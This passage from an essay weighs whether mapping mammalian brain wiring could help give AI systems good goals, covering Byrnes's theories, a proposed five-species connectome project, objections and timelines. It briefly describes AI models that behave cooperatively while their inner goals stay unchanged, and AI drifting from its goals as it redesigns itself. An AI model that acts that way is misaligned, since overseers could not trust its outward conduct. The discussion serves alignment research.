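Maps could help to correct this. Byrnes expects more mapping to speed up work on rewards a good deal but work on learning only slightly, because a map of the cortex mostly records what one animal learned. He also thinks complete human maps would make whole-brain emulation more plausible. He would like that option, though he doubts that emulations could arrive before other kinds of AGI.

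The evidence so far supports Byrnes's claim about the cortex, since nobody has inferred a learning rule from a cortical wiring map. His separation of goals from abilities is less convincing. He says choosing a reward function usually doesn't help in building AGI, but inborn rewards can make learning faster, as an infant's preference for faces probably does. In Liu's mushroom body model, mixing up the reward and punishment routes made learning worse. Researchers who work out how brains calculate rewards may therefore also find ways to train AI on less data.

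### Five brains with different social lives

Marblestone and Payne turn this idea into a project, the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative. They point out that companies train language models partly on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This improves a model's outward behaviour but doesn't seem to change its internal goals, much as a sociopath can act cooperatively without caring about anyone. Mammals have several, sometimes competing, reward signals that keep their drives in check. Marblestone and Payne want AI designers to be able to use the wiring behind those signals as a "reference design".

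The project would map a male and a female laboratory mouse, one prairie vole, one tree shrew and one naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form monogamous pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial and closer to primates, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Wiring shared by all of them would probably belong to the basic mammalian design, and wiring that differs might explain their different behaviour. Using several species should also stop researchers from reading too much into one animal.

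| Year | Planned result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install microscopes and publish images of 10 cubic millimetres of brain |
| 2 | Complete map of the male mouse, marked with cell types and main neurotransmitters |
| 3 | Label the reward circuits and release an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Add three more species and hold a public event to search the maps for steering circuits |
| 5 | Finish the data and open the facility to outside users |

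The schedule is very optimistic. The largest mouse projects under way aim to map 10 cubic millimetres in five years, and this project would need to map fifty times that volume by the end of its second year. The schedule gives no date for mapping the female mouse.

The US government has since taken an interest in brain mapping, mainly for reasons other than AI. A White House report of 21 July 2026 recommends "moonshot infrastructure" for mapping mammalian brains, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*. The benefits the report describes are medical, such as finding the circuits involved in depression, addiction and autism. Federal research agencies have 90 days to submit plans for carrying out the report's priorities, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations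 for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026). Byrnes, who had some role in Marblestone and Payne's essay, says a White House document on funding priorities cited the essay, and he may mean this report. Jason Shepherd, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, told The Transmitter he worries such projects will take money from basic research.

### From a map to a reward function

In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone says the goal would be to emulate the brain's methods of teaching itself. An engineer would not do this by loading a vole's hypothalamus into a computer, but would need a list of the steering signals, what triggers each one, and which parts of the learning subsystem it trains.

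The hard part is connecting fixed instincts to learned ideas. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of someone she admires feels shame, but her hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors, probably in and around the striatum. Each one receives input from many learned neurons and tries to predict one steering signal. Neurons that help the prediction keep their connections, and the others lose them. The simplest rule of this kind is

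$$\hat{s} = \sum_i w_i a_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,(s - \hat{s})\,a_i,$$

where $s$ is the actual signal, $\hat{s}$ the prediction, $a_i$ the activity of neuron $i$, $w_i$ the strength of its connection and $\eta$ the learning rate.

Suppose the signal is the one that makes a baby laugh. One neuron is active when a parent plays peekaboo and another when a lamp is on. Both connections start at 0, and $\eta$ is 0.5. First the parent plays peekaboo with the lamp on and the baby laughs, so both connections rise to 0.5. Next the lamp is on alone and the baby doesn't laugh, so the lamp connection falls to 0.25. Then the parent plays peekaboo in daylight and the baby laughs, so the peekaboo connection rises to 0.75. With repetition, the peekaboo connection approaches 1 and the lamp connection approaches 0. The instinct is now linked to a game that isn't specified in the genome, and more abstract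 kinds of humour could be learned in the same way.

Nobody has confirmed that brains contain Thought Assessors, but some evidence is consistent with the idea. The fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, so even a small brain has many separate training signals. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the tutor's song, which the bird has to learn. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal. A map could show where such signals start, what feeds into them and where they go.

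A comparison between species might find something like the fly's song detectors, which both sexes have but which connect to different circuits in each. But the fly researchers were guided by two known genes and a well-studied behaviour, and their estimate of how many neurons differ in wiring still changed a good deal between the preprint and publication. With only one vole, it would be hard to tell whether a difference from a mouse was typical of the species or specific to that individual.

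### Objections to copying a drive

Many steering circuits look after a body, and a program has no body temperature to regulate. An essay in The Transmitter argues that the body inevitably shapes how a brain works. Hormones and other chemicals are a further problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that common antidepressants change how people process emotion, and that one small variation in an enzyme measurably affects how they think. Marblestone and Payne plan to mark neurotransmitters and cell types on their maps, but their milestones don't mention receptors for neuropeptides, which Byrnes would like mapped. Marblestone's aim of emulating the method partly answers this objection, because an engineer could copy how an inborn signal trains a learner without copying any chemistry. Copying a particular drive, such as the vole's attachment to its mate, might require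 the chemistry too.

A map would also need a great deal of interpretation. Byrnes agrees that the data won't come with labels showing which cells are responsible for compassion. In comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he estimates that the steering subsystem has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that laboratories characterise about ten a year. At that pace, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. He would use maps to choose which groups to study first. This seems realistic, but the slow experiments would still be necessary.

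A copied drive may also fail in a system with different senses. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant is born sensitive to things that make other things move. These are usually hands, so the infant learns to recognise hands, and then learns where people are looking, because people tend to look at hands. An AI system trained on text lacks this starting point, so an engineer would have to find a substitute for every inborn cue.

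Differences in power may matter more. Social instincts evolved among animals of roughly similar strength, and Marblestone accepts that even a perfect understanding of them might not carry over to a superintelligent machine. He does mention Geoffrey Hinton's hopeful example of a baby, which strongly influences its far more capable mother. Human drives aren't reliably kind either, and Mineault and colleagues suggest keeping the useful rewards and leaving out those that encourage aggression or power-seeking. That is sensible, but each omission moves the system further from the only design known to work. Nobody knows whether human compassion depends on drives an engineer would want to remove.

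*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a deeper doubt about whether an AI system would keep its goals as it changed itself. Its author thinks research on rewards is probably safe but unlikely to solve this problem, because it avoids the question of how intelligence works. Byrnes replies that parents don't demand such guarantees about the next generation. The author answers that children share our values because they are human, whereas a machine starts without them. A brain map can't settle this disagreement because it shows how one kind of mind got its drives, but little about what happens when a mind redesigns itself.

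### Could mapping speed up dangerous AI?

The same essay argues that whole-brain emulation would be very valuable, but that attempting it would probably do harm, because researchers would learn to emulate parts of the brain long before they could emulate a person. AI companies could use those parts, fill the gaps with ordinary training, and get systems that are more capable without being more human. On this view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem is worse than solving none of it. The essay also claims that some groups are already looking for the brain's learning algorithm, and it names a company, Flourish, that reportedly has $500 million.

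Byrnes agrees about projects that aim at emulation but still supports mapping, because he thinks a complete map would do little to help someone build a cortex-like learner. The essay mostly exempts projects that only make maps, but is wary of publishing them. The two also differ on how to treat arguments that safety benefits justify speeding up AI. The essay compares the situation to a used-car lot, where a good deal probably exists but buyers can't identify it, so they should go elsewhere. It argues that too many people have justified speeding up AI by promising safety benefits that never came. Byrnes says researchers should still judge each case on its merits, and should accept a small risk of acceleration if the likely safety benefit is large.

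The only numerical estimate of the risk is small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AI forward by about a day. The calculation is rough, comes from an appendix that an AI model mostly wrote, and averages over outcomes that include a small chance of a real breakthrough. Marblestone and Payne's own plan also doesn't fully separate safety from capability, since they promote the maps as a template for energy-efficient chips and want to discuss brain-inspired hardware with defence agencies in the final year. Mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem would avoid most of these concerns. It would also involve much less tissue, since Byrnes puts the learning subsystem at more than 90% of the brain in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. However, it wouldn't show where many of the inputs to the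 steering circuits come from.

### Maps against the pace of AI

AI systems improved quickly through 2026 without a wiring map of any mammal's brain. The forecast dates for AGI and for such maps now overlap, and some forecasts put AGI first.

| Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whole mouse map | End of 2029 | Payne |
| Whole mouse map | 2033 to 2038 | Wellcome's recommended target |
| AGI | Probably 2031 to 2036 | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* |
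| AGI | More likely than not by the mid-2040s | Byrnes |
| Basic human map | About 2040, or 2050 or later with less money | Byrnes |

In 2023, Byrnes wrote that it was "not crazy" to hope for a human brain map in the 2030s, but he meant only that it wasn't impossible. The computation used in the largest AI training runs has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. If that continued until 2033, the largest runs would use nearly 8,000 times as much as today's, though growth may well slow before then.

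This timetable weakens the case for using maps to improve AI's abilities. By the time a mouse map exists, AI companies will probably have found other ways to get most of the abilities it could offer. Physical skill is the most likely exception. Byrnes points out that a person learns to drive in about 30 hours, whereas self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and about $5 billion. But he attributes the human advantage to the brain's general learning ability, which he expects maps to reveal least about.

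Timing is an even bigger problem for the safety case. Knowledge of how to give AI good goals is worth most before anyone builds a very powerful system, whereas a new ability is still useful if it arrives late. By Byrnes's own estimates, there is a good chance that a human brain map will arrive after AGI, and interpreting it could take years more. He replies that work which can't be hurried should start early, and that later researchers would still benefit from the data. Marblestone adds that if large language models are enough to reach AGI, Byrnes's model of the brain offers little guidance on making it safe.

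These two problems are related, which helps the safety case somewhat. Byrnes expects language models to level off before they reach AGI. If he is right, AGI will probably take longer and is more likely to resemble a brain, so the maps would be more likely to arrive in time and be relevant. If he is wrong, they will probably be both late and irrelevant. The mapping project is therefore a bet that he is right, and at $150 million it is cheap by the standards of AI spending.
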